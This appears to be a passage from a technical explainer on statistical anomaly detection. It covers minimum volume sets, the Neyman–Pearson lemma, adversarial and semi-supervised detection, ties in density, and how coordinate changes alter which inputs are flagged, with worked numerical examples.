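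This comparison still favours scores that detect uniform anomalies. In the table, a score's power against them is one minus its accepted length, so ranking scores by volume is the same as ranking them by this power. If anomalies instead follow the density f1(x) = 3x², the order reverses. At α = 0.05, the score with the worst curve detects 7.4 percent of them, and the score with the best curve detects 1.1 percent.

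Goix compared three detectors on 12 real datasets, which gives 36 pairs of detectors. The area under the mass-volume curve, for accepted probabilities from 90 to 99.9 percent, ranked the same detector higher as the ROC curve, which requires labels, in 75 percent of pairs. Random choice would agree with the ROC curve in 50 percent.

Volume is hard to compute in many dimensions. The usual method is to scatter random points over a box and count how many the detector accepts. Clémençon and Thomas used a million points for a two-dimensional example. For seven datasets with more features, Goix averaged the results over random subsets of five features, which cannot reveal anomalies that appear only in combinations of more than five.

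In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a mass-volume measure to choose among 297 detector configurations on 39 datasets. The chosen configurations were not significantly better than randomly selected ones. However, they measured the length of the range of scores given to accepted inputs, rather than the volume those inputs occupy. Halving every score halves this length without changing which inputs the detector flags, so their result is evidence against using score ranges and leaves the original mass-volume curve largely untested.

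## The Neyman-Pearson argument for optimality

Ranking scores by volume gives the same order as ranking them by power when the anomaly density f1 is uniform, but the opposite order when f1(x) = 3x². Whether the minimum volume set is the best nominal region therefore depends on f1, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma of 1933 gives the exact dependence.

### The best region for two known densities

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, began with a test between two fully specified distributions. Suppose we know both f0 and f1, and let P1(S) be the probability that an anomaly falls in a set S. A detector that flags the inputs in a region R has false-alarm rate P0(R) and power P1(R). Neyman and Pearson looked for the region with the most power among those with the same false-alarm rate, and called it the best critical region.

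Their lemma identifies it. Let

R* = {x : f1(x) ≥ k f0(x)},

with the constant k > 0 set so that P0(R*) = α. Then no region with a false-alarm rate of α or less has more power than R*.

The proof exchanges pieces of two regions, as the earlier proof about volume did. Let R be any region with P0(R) ≤ α.

1. The overlap of R and R* contributes equally to both, so P0(R∖R*) ≤ P0(R*∖R).
2. Everywhere in R*∖R, f1 is at least k f0, so P1(R*∖R) ≥ kP0(R*∖R).
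3. Everywhere in R∖R*, f1 is below k f0, so P1(R∖R*) ≤ kP0(R∖R*).

Together these give

P1(R*∖R) ≥ kP0(R*∖R) ≥ kP0(R∖R*) ≥ P1(R∖R*).

Adding the power from the overlap to both ends gives P1(R*) ≥ P1(R).

Each flagged point adds f0 to the false-alarm rate and f1 to the power, so the likelihood ratio f1/f0 is the power gained per unit of false alarms. A detector with a limited budget α should spend it where the ratio is highest. (If many points share one value of the ratio, there may be no k that spends exactly α, unless the detector flags some inputs at random.)

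The lemma explains the best entries in the earlier table of four rules. At α = 5 percent, no detector can beat the upper tail's 91 percent detection rate against anomalies centred on 3, or the central strip's 99.8 percent against the stuck sensor, because each of these two rules flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio for that type of anomaly.

Neyman and Pearson worked through tests of the mean of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. One rejection region is best against every higher mean, and another is best against every lower mean. If the mean could be higher or lower, no region is best against all the alternatives, and "some further principle must be introduced". Anomaly detection has an extreme form of this difficulty, because f1 could be any density other than f0.

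### From the lemma to the minimum volume set

For minimum volume sets, the further principle is an assumption about f1. The argument runs as follows.

1. Anomalies have a density f1 with respect to the reference measure μ.
2. This density is uniform, so f1 equals a constant c wherever normal inputs can occur.
3. The likelihood ratio is therefore c/f0(x), which is high exactly where f0 is low.
4. By the lemma, the best detector flags the points of lowest density until they hold a share α of the nominal probability. The points that remain form a density level set of probability 1 − α, which is a minimum volume set.

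Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions, and steps 3 and 4 follow from them. A shorter argument gives the same conclusion. If anomalies are uniformly distributed, a nominal region A has a miss rate of cμ(A), so the smallest region misses the fewest anomalies.

Scott and Nowak state the result in the closing remarks of their paper. If μ is a probability measure and P0 has a density with respect to it, the minimum volume set of probability 1 − α is the acceptance region of the most powerful test, at false-alarm rate α, of "the input comes from P0" against "the input comes from μ". Length is a probability measure on the interval from 0 to 1, where its total is 1, but not on the whole line, because no distribution can be uniform over an infinite range. To use length with a Gaussian nominal distribution, we first have to restrict the anomalies to some large but finite range.

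The first premise can fail too. Suppose normal readings follow the standard bell curve and a dead sensor returns exactly 0 every time. These anomalies have no density, because all their probability lies at a single point, which has zero length. The minimum volume detector accepts them all. Also flagging the value 0 would catch every one without raising the false-alarm rate, since a normal reading is exactly 0 with probability zero.

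Most work on novelty detection adopts the second premise implicitly, by flagging inputs of low density, as Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) observe in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006) state it explicitly in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, calling μ "a prior on the distribution for anomalies". They also apply it directly by drawing artificial points from a uniform distribution, labeling them as anomalies, and training an ordinary two-class classifier to separate them from the normal data under a limit on false alarms.

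### What "uniformly most powerful" covers

In the mixture (1 − π)f0 + πf1 that Zhao and Saligrama test for, the share π is usually unknown, which might seem to call for a different detector at each value. Blanchard and colleagues show why it does not. Dividing the mixture density by f0 gives

(1 − π) + π f1(x)/f0(x).

For any π above 0, this is an increasing function of f1/f0, so it ranks inputs in the same order as f1/f0 and gives the same highest-valued region at a given α. That region is therefore best for every π above 0, and a detector can use it without estimating π.

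The probability of flagging an input does change with π. If R has false-alarm rate α, it flags an input from the mixture with probability (1 − π)α + πP1(R). With f0(x) = 2x, as in the running example, the minimum volume detector at α = 0.05 flags 22.4 percent of inputs when all of them are uniform anomalies, 6.7 percent when a tenth are, and 5.2 percent when a hundredth are. No detector with the same false-alarm rate flags a larger share in any of these cases.

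A test is uniformly most powerful if it is the best test against every alternative under consideration. Zhao and Saligrama prove that flagging inputs with p(η) ≤ α has this property when the alternatives differ only in π and share one density f1, which must be used to compute the p-value. For anomalies that are not uniform, they therefore give a modified score that includes f1 explicitly. "Uniformly" here means for every value of π, not for every possible anomaly, and is unrelated to the uniform density. A detector built for uniform anomalies is uniformly most powerful against every mixture of f0 with the uniform density, but the theorem does not cover its performance against other kinds of anomalies.

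### Why anomalies have small p-values

Zhao and Saligrama's proof works with the p-values themselves. Take the general definition, in which a higher likelihood ratio means a smaller p-value, and let r(u) be the ratio at points whose p-value is u. By construction, r falls as u rises. Suppose also that there are no ties and that f0 is positive wherever f1 is. Then for an anomaly X,

P1(p(X) ≤ u) = ∫ f1(x) dx = ∫ r(p(x)) f0(x) dx = ∫₀ᵘ r(v) dv,

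where the first two integrals run over the points with p(x) ≤ u. The last step holds because p-values are uniform on normal inputs. So the p-values of anomalies have density r(u), which decreases from left to right. Under the mixture the density is (1 − π) + πr(u), which also decreases.

A detector with false-alarm rate α can flag any set of p-values with total length α. If the density r of the p-values of anomalies is decreasing, the interval from 0 to α holds more probability than any other such set, so flagging the smallest p-values is best. Since r averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, it averages at least 1 between 0 and α, and the power is at least α. A detector built from the correct f1 therefore never does worse than flagging inputs at random with the same false-alarm rate.

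For f0(x) = 2x and uniform anomalies, p(η) = η² and the ratio is 1/(2η). This gives r(u) = 1/(2√u). The area under this curve from 0 to 0.05 is √0.05, or about 0.224, which matches the power given above.

Blanchard and colleagues make the same point about ordinary significance tests. Rejecting null hypotheses with small p-values, as researchers often do, is optimal only if the p-values have a decreasing density under the alternative. If the alternative is a mixture of several normal distributions, for instance, the best rejection region for the original measurement may be several separate intervals, which no single cut-off on the usual p-value can reproduce.

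### Power when anomalies are not uniform

The minimum volume detector in the running example has a power of 0.224 against uniform anomalies at α = 0.05, compared with 0.025 for flagging the top end. Flagging the top end has the higher power when f1(x) = 3x², at 0.074 compared with 0.011 for the minimum volume detector.

In the second case, the minimum volume detector flags about one anomaly in 90 but one normal input in 20, so a flagged input is less likely to be an anomaly than an input picked at random. The likelihood ratio rises with x, so by the lemma no detector with this false-alarm rate has power above 0.074. Reversing the exchange argument shows that none has less power than the minimum volume detector.

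The table compares the two detectors for a whole family of anomaly densities.

| Anomaly density f1(x) | Power, flagging below 0.224 | Power, flagging above 0.975 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/√x | 0.473 | 0.013 |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.224 | 0.025 |
| 1.5√x | 0.106 | 0.038 |
| 2x (same as normal) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3x² | 0.011 | 0.074 |
| 5x⁴ | 0.0006 | 0.120 |

The minimum volume detector is the best one in each of the first three rows, although the anomaly distribution is uniform in only one of them. In the third row, anomalies even tend to have high readings, though less strongly than normal inputs do. The second premise is therefore stronger than necessary, since it is enough for the likelihood ratio to fall as the nominal density rises. The argument fails when anomalies are more concentrated in the dense part of the nominal distribution than normal inputs are.

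The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Davenport and colleagues trained detectors on one class from each of five benchmark datasets and treated the other class as anomalies. In some cases the estimated minimum volume set did nearly as well as a classifier trained on examples of both classes. They concluded that the uniform prior is "often quite robust".

Blanchard and colleagues ran a similar test on 18 datasets, including those five. They measured how often a low-density detector ranked a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal input, where guessing would give 50 percent. The detector scored between 65 and 99.9 percent on the five shared datasets, but it did worse than guessing on three of the others, scoring 46 percent on web, 42 percent on splice and 26 percent on ionosphere. In those three, as under 3x², the anomalies tended to lie where the estimated nominal density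 was higher than at typical normal inputs, which no one could have learned from the normal examples alone.

### A limit on how concentrated anomalies can be

Root and colleagues replace the assumption that f1 is uniform with the weaker assumption that it never exceeds some constant C. The miss rate of a nominal region A is the integral of f1 over A, so it is at most Cμ(A). Minimising the volume μ(A) minimises this bound.

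The bound is also tight. If Cμ(A) is below 1, anomalies could have density C throughout A and the rest of their probability outside it, which makes the miss rate exactly Cμ(A). The minimum volume set therefore has the lowest worst-case miss rate against all anomalies with density at most C. If a detector's designer knows only that the density is at most C, this is a better reason to use the minimum volume set than the claim that anomalies are uniform.

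The guarantee is useful only if the nominal region is small. Suppose nominal inputs are pairs of standard normal measurements and anomalies lie in a square of side 20 (area 400). The minimum volume set at α = 0.05 is a disc of area 18.8. If the anomaly density is nowhere more than twice the uniform density of 1/400, the detector misses at most 9.4 percent of anomalies. If the anomaly density can reach ten times the uniform density, the bound rises to 47 percent.

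In the running example the nominal region has length 0.776, so the bound exceeds 1 when C is above 1.29. The density 3x² reaches 3, which gives a bound of 2.33 and therefore no limit on the miss rate. With C = 3, anomalies could lie entirely inside any region that holds 95 percent of the nominal probability. Every such region then has a worst-case miss rate of 1, so the criterion does not favor the smallest.

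Root and colleagues go further and call the minimum volume rule uniformly most powerful in this setting, but the bound does not support that claim. The density 3x² satisfies the bound with C = 3, yet the rule is the worst available against that density. The assumption limits how badly the rule can perform, but does not justify calling it the best against any particular kind of anomaly. It also requires a value for C, which cannot be determined from normal data.

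### An adversary who chooses the anomalies

An intruder or spammer may choose inputs to escape detection. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2006), in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*, treat detection as a game against such an opponent. The detector's designer knows the nominal distribution exactly and picks a rule with false-alarm rate at most α. The adversary then picks the distribution of anomalies. El-Yaniv and Nisenson asked whether flagging the least probable inputs is optimal, and reported finding no formal justification for this approach in the literature, although most papers relied on it.

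If a rule always accepts some inputs, an adversary who knows the rule and faces no restrictions can use one of them every time, which reduces the power to zero. The most any rule can guarantee is to catch a share α of the anomalies, and the designer can achieve this only by flagging every input with probability α, regardless of its value.

To get a useful result, El-Yaniv and Nisenson restrict the adversary. For a finite set of possible inputs and deterministic rules, they prove that flagging the least probable inputs has the best worst case under two conditions. Roughly, these require that an adversary who can favour common inputs be equally free to favour rare ones. First, if the adversary has an attack that uses a common input more than a rare one, it must also have an attack that changes only how much those two inputs are used, with the rare input used at least as much as the common one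 was, and the common input used no more than the rare one was. Second, the adversary must be able to swap the roles of any two inputs with equal nominal probability.

Flagging the rarest inputs can be suboptimal when the adversary has only one attack and it favours common inputs. In their counterexample, three inputs have nominal probabilities of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, and α is 0.1, so the detector can flag either the first or the second but not both. If anomalies produce these inputs with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, flagging the second input catches twice as many anomalies as flagging the first, even though the first is rarer.

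El-Yaniv and Nisenson then study an adversary who must choose an anomaly distribution at least a distance Λ from the nominal one. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(f1/f0) over the anomalies. Flagging the least probable inputs is still the best deterministic rule against this adversary. But in simulations with 50 possible inputs and α = 0.05, the best randomised rules had much lower worst-case miss rates until Λ became large, and both kinds of rule were ineffective when Λ was small.

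The restriction also limits the adversary less than it seems to. If every input has a nominal probability of at most 2^(−Λ), an adversary can meet the distance requirement by using any single input repeatedly, and is then as free as before. With Λ = 3, the requirement limits the adversary only if some normal input has a probability above one eighth, and continuous measurements rarely produce any single value that often. The longer version of the work, El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, emphasizes how much of the problem remains even when the designer knows f0 perfectly. Collecting more normal data does not reveal what the adversary can do.

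The game is therefore a reason to use the minimum volume rule as a precaution against an opponent with the right kind of freedom, but it does not show that the rule has the most power against the anomalies that actually occur.

### Learning the ratio from unlabelled inputs

Blanchard and colleagues replace the assumption about f1 with a second sample, made up of unlabelled inputs such as those a detector receives in use. A fraction π of these are anomalies, so their density is (1 − π)f0 + πf1. By the mixture argument, the ratio of this density to f0 ranks inputs in the same order as f1/f0. A classifier trained to tell the unlabelled inputs from the normal examples, with its false-alarm rate held at α, therefore estimates the best region for detecting the anomalies, and training it doesn't require knowing f1 or π.

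Suppose f0(x) = 2x, f1(x) = 3x² and a fifth of the unlabelled inputs are anomalies. The ratio of the unlabelled density to the nominal one is 0.8 + 0.3x, which rises with x. The method therefore flags the largest values of x and reaches the maximum power of 0.074, compared with 0.011 for the minimum volume detector. A single anomaly at 0.98 looks normal, but a large unlabelled sample would contain more inputs near 1 than expected under f0.

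According to El-Yaniv and Nisenson, Minter proposed a precursor to this idea in 1975, a rule that compares the density of the class of interest with the density of all inputs together. Unlike the method of Blanchard and colleagues, Minter's rule required the user to know or estimate the share of inputs that belong to the class.

This method needs enough anomalies in the unlabelled sample. In the example, the ratio varies only between 0.8 and 1.1, and with a smaller proportion of anomalies π it would be flatter and harder to estimate. Blanchard and colleagues prove that an excess error in separating the unlabelled inputs from the normal ones can become 1/π times as large in the miss rate for anomalies. If one unlabelled input in a hundred is an anomaly, an excess error of 0.001 in the separation can become an excess of 0.1 in the miss rate.

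Their experiments show the effect. When half the unlabelled inputs were anomalies, the method ranked anomalies better than the low-density detector on 14 of the 18 datasets, and on ionosphere the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 26 to 93 percent. When a tenth were anomalies, it was better on only 7, though some of the smaller datasets then had fewer than ten anomalies to learn from. With none, its results were close to guessing on every dataset, and it was better only on the 3 where the low-density detector did worse than guessing.

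The method also learns only the anomalies that have already occurred. If a machine later develops a new kind of fault, f1 changes, and the region that was best for the old faults may accept the new ones.

The unlabelled sample might contain no anomalies, so Blanchard and colleagues add a small number of artificial, uniformly distributed points to it. If the sample contains enough real anomalies, they outweigh these points. If it contains none, the classifier has only the uniform points to separate from the normal data, and it estimates a minimum volume set.

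## Flat density regions and ties

The proof that normal inputs have uniform p-values assumed that two random normal inputs have the same density with probability zero. The same assumption ensures that the detector's false-alarm rate is exactly α and that the minimum volume set is unique. It fails when the nominal density has a flat region, meaning a set of positive probability on which the density is constant.

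### A density with two steps

Suppose f0 is 0.8 between 0 and 1 and 0.2 between 1 and 2. The interval from 1 to 2 holds 20 percent of the probability and has the lowest density where normal readings occur, so every reading in it has a p-value of 0.2. Every reading between 0 and 1 has a p-value of 1.

At α = 0.05, the rule p(η) ≤ α flags nothing between 0 and 2. It raises no false alarms, but it also detects no anomalies in that range. Raising α changes nothing until it reaches 0.2, when the rule flags the whole range and 20 percent of normal inputs, so no choice of α gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

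Minimum volume sets of probability 0.95 still exist, but there are infinitely many of them. Each has total length 1.75 and consists of the interval from 0 to 1, which has probability 0.8, and a part of the strip with length 0.75, which adds the other 0.15. Any part of that length works, in one piece or several. The set of points with p(η) ≥ 0.05 is the whole interval from 0 to 2, so it is no longer a minimum volume set of probability 0.95.

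Papers do not always state the condition that rules this out. Clémençon and Sabourin's survey describes the level set as the unique solution of the minimum volume problem whenever the density is bounded. The two-step density is bounded by 0.8, but its level set is too long by 0.25 and the solution is not unique. Clémençon and Thomas's extra assumption that the density has no flat parts is therefore needed.

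### Breaking ties at random

The detector can reach a false-alarm rate of exactly 5 percent by flagging each reading in the strip with probability 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Adding a random number to the p-value has the same effect. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each input, and define

p(η) = P0(x : f0(x) < f0(η)) + U · P0(x : f0(x) = f0(η)).

In the strip this gives 0.2U, which is at most 0.05 when U ≤ 0.25. Between 0 and 1 it gives 0.2 + 0.8U, which is never below 0.2.

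The randomised p-value is uniform on normal inputs for any f0. Suppose that a group of tied inputs has probability m, and that inputs of lower density have total probability s. The ordinary p-value is s + m for the whole group, while the randomised one is spread evenly over the interval from s to s + m. A normal input belongs to the group with probability m, the length of that interval. Different groups fill different intervals, and inputs without ties keep their ordinary p-values. For the general form of the p-value, the same randomisation works with −f1/f0 in place of f0.

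The Neyman–Pearson lemma also requires this random flagging when many points share one likelihood ratio. The table compares random flagging with three fixed rules for the two-step density. Anomalies are uniform over the range named in each column.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Power, anomalies from 0 to 2 | Power, anomalies from 1 to 1.25 | Power, anomalies from 1.75 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
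| Flag the top quarter of the strip | 5% | 12.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Flag a quarter of strip readings at random | 5% | 12.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Flag the whole strip | 20% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

If anomalies are spread evenly over the whole range, flagging a fixed quarter of the strip works as well as flagging a quarter of its points at random, because the likelihood ratio is the same everywhere in the strip. If the anomalies in the strip gather in one part of it, a fixed quarter may catch all or none of them, while random flagging still catches a quarter on average. The randomised rules of El-Yaniv and Nisenson had a similar advantage against an adversary.

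With a random verdict, two identical readings can receive different answers, and the operator can give no reason except the draw. Retesting also changes the error rates. If staff retest every flagged reading and accept it once it passes, only 1.6 percent of strip readings fail three times in a row, so the detector loses most of its remaining power. Computing U from the input by a fixed formula makes the verdict repeatable, but it flags the same quarter of the strip every time, which an adversary could learn to avoid. A second measurement that separates the tied inputs is a better tie-breaker if one is available.

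The conservative alternative to randomising is to keep the ordinary p-value and accept a false-alarm rate below α. The rate falls short of α by less than the probability of the tied group at the threshold. If no tied group holds more than 0.1 percent of the probability, the shortfall is less than 0.1 percentage points, and randomising brings little benefit. With the two-step density, the false-alarm rate drops to zero and the detector cannot flag any anomalies inside the range.

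### Counts and rounded measurements

Ties are unavoidable in discrete data, because each possible value has a positive probability. Suppose the input is the number of heads in ten coin tosses, normal coins are fair, and the size of a set is the number of outcomes in it. The least probable outcomes are 0 and 10 heads, each with a p-value of 0.002, followed by 1 and 9 heads, each with 0.021, and 2 and 8 heads, each with 0.109.

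At α = 0.05 the detector flags 0, 1, 9 and 10 heads, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent. No region gives exactly 5 percent, because every set of outcomes has a probability that is a multiple of 1/1024, and 0.05 is not one. To reach exactly 5 percent, the detector must also flag 2 or 8 heads with probability about 0.32.

Rounding a continuous measurement also creates ties, but they usually matter little. If readings from the standard bell curve are rounded to one decimal place, a reading of 2.0 has a p-value of 0.051, so the detector flags only readings of at least 2.1 in absolute value. Its false-alarm rate is then 4.0 percent, compared with 4.9 percent when readings are rounded to two decimal places.

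### What different papers assume

To get their sharper error bounds, Scott and Nowak assume that the nominal distribution has a density (A1) and that, for every probability between 0 and 1, a minimum volume set exists and has exactly that probability (A2). They note that A2 holds if the density has no plateaus at positive levels, but can also hold if it has them. The two-step density satisfies both assumptions, while the coin tosses violate A2. So A1 and A2 guarantee that some region has the right false-alarm rate, but not that the region is unique or that the p-value is uniform.

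To ensure uniqueness, Scott and Nowak add the condition that the points with density exactly γ have zero volume. Without it, an estimated region can have the right volume and probability but never converge to a single set. For example, a detector refitted daily on two-step data could accept all readings up to 1.75 one day and all readings except those from 1 to 1.25 the next. Both regions are optimal, but they differ over a total length of 0.5.

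Zhao and Saligrama instead require that the likelihood ratio f1/f0 have no "non-zero flat spots", a phrase they do not define. It could mean spots where the ratio is constant at a non-zero value, or spots of non-zero size. Still, the ratio is the right function to restrict, because the general p-value ranks inputs by it. If anomalies follow the density f1(x) = x/2 between 0 and 2, the ratio rises throughout the strip even though f0 is flat there. The p-value in the strip is 0.2(2 − η), and at α = 0.05 the detector flags readings of 1.75 or more without random draws.

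Conversely, the ratio can be flat where the nominal density is not. The density f0(x) = 2x has no flat parts, but if anomalies follow the nominal distribution restricted to its lower half, below 0.707, the ratio is 2 for every reading below 0.707 and 0 for every reading above it. The p-value then takes only the values 0.5 and 1.

Root and colleagues give the phrase a definition. A function f has no non-zero flat spots if there is a constant M such that, for every point x and every σ > 0,

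μ{y : |f(y) − f(x)| < σ} < Mσ.

Letting σ shrink to zero shows that, under this bound, no tied set can have positive measure. The bound is much stronger than that, since it also limits how slowly f may change near any point. It fails for the standard bell curve. Near the peak, the density at y is about 0.2y² lower than at 0, so the points with density within σ of the peak density form an interval of length about 4.5√σ. This length is about 450 times σ when σ = 0.0001 and about 4,500 times σ when σ = 0.000001, so no constant M is large enough. If anomalies are uniform over a finite range, the likelihood ratio has a trough of the same shape at 0, so the bound fails for it too.

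The optimality proof still holds because it doesn't use the bound and requires only that ties have probability zero. The bell curve meets this requirement because it takes each value below its maximum at just two points. Replacing the bound with this weaker requirement would extend the theorem to the bell curve while keeping every case it already covers.

Regions where f0 is zero are flat, but they don't affect the distribution of p-values because normal inputs fall there with probability zero. This is why Scott and Nowak exclude plateaus only at positive levels. In the two-step example, the density is zero everywhere outside the interval from 0 to 2, and any input there has a p-value of 0, even with randomisation.

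To prove that an estimated p-value converges to the true one, Zhao and Saligrama assume that f0 stays above some positive constant wherever it is not zero. The true p-value can be uniform without this assumption. For example, f0(x) = 2x violates it by falling to zero at the left end, but its true p-value, η², is uniform.

### Nearly flat densities at the threshold

A density without flat regions can still be nearly flat at the edge of the nominal region, which makes the edge hard to locate from a sample. A small error in the estimated density then moves many points across the threshold. Conditions that limit this effect are called margin conditions.

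Tsybakov (1997), in *On Nonparametric Estimation of Density Level Sets*, describes the steepness at the edge by an exponent κ. Near the edge, the gap |f0(x) − γ| must be comparable to the κ-th power of the distance from x to the edge. The exponent is 0 if the density jumps at the edge, and 1 if it crosses the threshold with a nonzero slope, as the bell curve does at α = 0.05. A value above 1 may mean the density has a peak, a trough or a point of inflection at that level.

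Tsybakov derived the fastest rate at which any estimator can approach the true region for the worst density in each class. The table gives his rates for convex regions in the plane, with error measured as the area where the estimated and true regions differ. The last column follows from the rates.

| Density at the edge | κ | Best rate for n examples | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
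| Jumps | 0 | n^(−2/3) | 2.8 times as much |
| Crosses at a steady slope | 1 | n^(−2/7) | 11 times as much |
| Levels off like a parabola | 2 | n^(−2/11) | 45 times as much |

The difficulty thus depends on α as well as on f0. For the two-step density, α = 0.2 puts the region's edge where the density jumps between 0.8 and 0.2, which is the easiest case. At α = 0.05 the threshold lies on the plateau, so there is no single region to estimate.

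Other papers use a weaker condition. Rigollet and Vert (2009), in *Optimal rates for plug-in estimators of density level sets*, trace it to Polonik's *Measuring Mass Concentrations and Estimating Density Contour Clusters* (1995). In Tsybakov's version, the set where f0 is within δ of γ has volume at most a constant times δ^(1/κ), for small δ. With κ = 1 this resembles the bound of Root and colleagues, but it applies only at the threshold. For the bell curve at α = 0.05, the set has length about 35δ, so the condition holds. The stricter bound fails at the peak, but the peak is irrelevant to a detector with a low false-alarm rate.

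Rigollet and Vert's version counts only points whose density differs from γ, so it allows a plateau at exactly that level. They illustrate the problem this can cause with a density that is 1/2 between 0 and 1 and lower elsewhere, and a threshold of 1/2. However small the error, an estimated density that is too high across the plateau puts all of it above the threshold, and one that is too low puts all of it below.

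Their remedy is to shift the threshold by an offset that shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than the estimation error. Raising the threshold reliably excludes the plateau, and lowering it reliably includes the plateau. For the two-step density, this recovers the interval from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 2, respectively. The offset makes the estimate stable, but it cannot produce a false-alarm rate of 5 percent because neither interval has probability 0.95.

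The region's slow convergence also harms the detector less than the rate suggests. Points with density close to γ add almost nothing to E(A), the term in Ohn's formula that measures wasted volume, so misplacing them reduces power against uniform anomalies only slightly. When a one-dimensional density has bounded slope near the threshold and κ is 2, Rigollet and Vert's rates imply that, apart from logarithmic factors, the length on which the estimated and true regions disagree shrinks like n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. The shortfall in Hartigan's criterion, which is γ times E(A), shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much.

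## Why the choice of coordinates matters

Whether a density has a flat region depends on how the inputs are recorded. The density f0(x) = 2x has none, since it rises throughout the interval from 0 to 1. If we record the square of each reading, the nominal density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and a detector based on low density can no longer rank values in that range. Yet the squares carry the same information, because taking the square root recovers every reading.

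Two coordinates can both be natural, yet which points are rare can depend on which one is used. When points land uniformly on a disc of radius 1, their distance x from the centre has density 2x, so points near the centre are rare on this scale. The share of the disc's area closer to the centre than such a point is x², which is uniformly distributed, so no point is rarer than any other when position is measured by area.

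### How a re-encoding changes the density

Let z = h(x) be an invertible and differentiable re-encoding of the input. A short interval of length dx around x has probability f0(x)dx. After the re-encoding, the same inputs fill an interval of length |h′(x)|dx and have the same probability, so the density of z is

f0(x) / |h′(x)|.

This is the change-of-variables formula. In several dimensions, the factor by which h stretches volume near x (the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant) replaces |h′(x)|. The density falls where h spreads inputs out and rises where h packs them together.

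A linear re-encoding, like the earlier change from metres to centimetres, leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, note that this includes standardisation, the common step of subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Taking logarithms or powers of the inputs can change the ranking.

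For z = x², the stretch factor 2x cancels the density 2x, so z has constant density. For z = x⁴, the stretch factor is 4x³, so z has density 1/(2x²), or 1/(2√z), which falls as z rises. At α = 0.05, the detector for z = x⁴ accepts z from 0 to 0.9025, which means it flags readings of x above 0.975. The detector on the original scale flagged readings below 0.224, so the two never flag the same reading.

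The p-value of a reading η changes from η² to 1 − η², the rival map from the earlier section on p-values, so a reading of 0.1 goes from 0.01 to 0.99. The false-alarm rate is still 5 percent, so no amount of normal data can show which map is right. The mass-volume curve can't show this either, because it measures volume on whatever scale the user has chosen. The region [0.224, 1] is the shortest on the scale of x, but on the scale of x⁴ its length is 0.9975, while the rival map's region has length 0.9025.

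The table extends the comparison to other powers of x. The last two columns describe anomalies that are uniform on the recorded scale.

| Recorded quantity | Nominal density at x | Readings flagged at α = 5% | Density of these anomalies in x | Power against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 4x^1.5 | below 0.224 | 0.5/√x | 47.3% |
| x | 2x | below 0.224 | 1 | 22.4% |
| x² | 1 | one in twenty, at random | 2x | 5.0% |
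| x³ | 2/(3x) | above 0.975 | 3x² | 7.4% |
| x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | above 0.975 | 4x³ | 9.8% |

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, each detector is the best one against anomalies that are uniformly distributed in the coordinate it uses. Anomalies with density 3x², against which the minimum volume detector did badly, are uniform in the coordinate x³.

A change of coordinates can turn the least anomalous point into the most anomalous one. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026), a review of searches for unknown signals in physics, gives the example of a quantity y with an exponential density, which is highest at y = 0. The density of √y is zero at the same point, so the point's p-value is 1 when computed from the density of y and 0 when computed from the density of √y.

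### Le Lan and Dinh's argument

Le Lan and Dinh use this dependence to argue against density-based detection. They treat an input as one possible record of an underlying object. A photograph can be stored as a grid of pixels, as a JPEG file or in encrypted form without changing the object in it. A perfect classifier for one format can be turned into a perfect classifier for any other by first converting the input back to the original format.

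They ask the same of anomaly detection. Their principle is that, given unlimited data and modelling capacity, a method should flag the same objects under any continuous invertible re-encoding of the data. Whether an object is an anomaly is supposed to depend on the object itself, and such a re-encoding loses no information about it.

Density-based methods violate this principle even under familiar changes of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh use a three-dimensional Gaussian in spherical coordinates, and the two-dimensional case is similar. Changing to polar coordinates multiplies the density by r, the distance from the centre. In Cartesian coordinates, the minimum volume set at α = 0.05 is a disc of radius 2.45. In polar coordinates, it is a ring from r = 0.11 to r = 2.50, so the detector flags the points closest to the centre, which are the most normal in Cartesian coordinates.

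Three constructions show how far the effect can go.

1. **Any ranking can disappear.** In one dimension, replacing x by the probability of a smaller value gives a uniform distribution. For f0(x) = 2x this probability is x², the re-encoding used above. In several dimensions, a Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement does the same one coordinate at a time, each time using the distribution of that coordinate given the earlier ones. The result is uniform on a cube, where every point has density 1.
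2. **Any ranking can take its place.** Choose a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. Leave all coordinates but the last unchanged, and replace the last by the integral of f0/s along it. The stretch factor is then f0/s, so the new density is f0 divided by f0/s, which is s. In the running example, the score 1/(2x²) leads to x⁴. Someone could pick a ball of perfectly normal inputs with probability α, give it a lower score than everything else, and so make the detector flag exactly that ball.
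3. **Fixing the distribution does not help.** In two or more dimensions, for any two points inside the range of the data, some continuous re-encoding swaps them and leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was. The main step is a rotation about the midpoint of the two points, by half a turn at their distance from it and by less and less further out.

The third construction matters for models that learn to map their data to a standard Gaussian, because different mappings can put different objects in the tails even when the mapped data are exactly Gaussian. In a one-dimensional counterpart of the running example, x is the sine of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The cosine, √(1 − x²), has the same density as the sine, so their histograms look the same. A detector working with cosines flags values below 0.224, which belong to angles whose sines are above 0.975.

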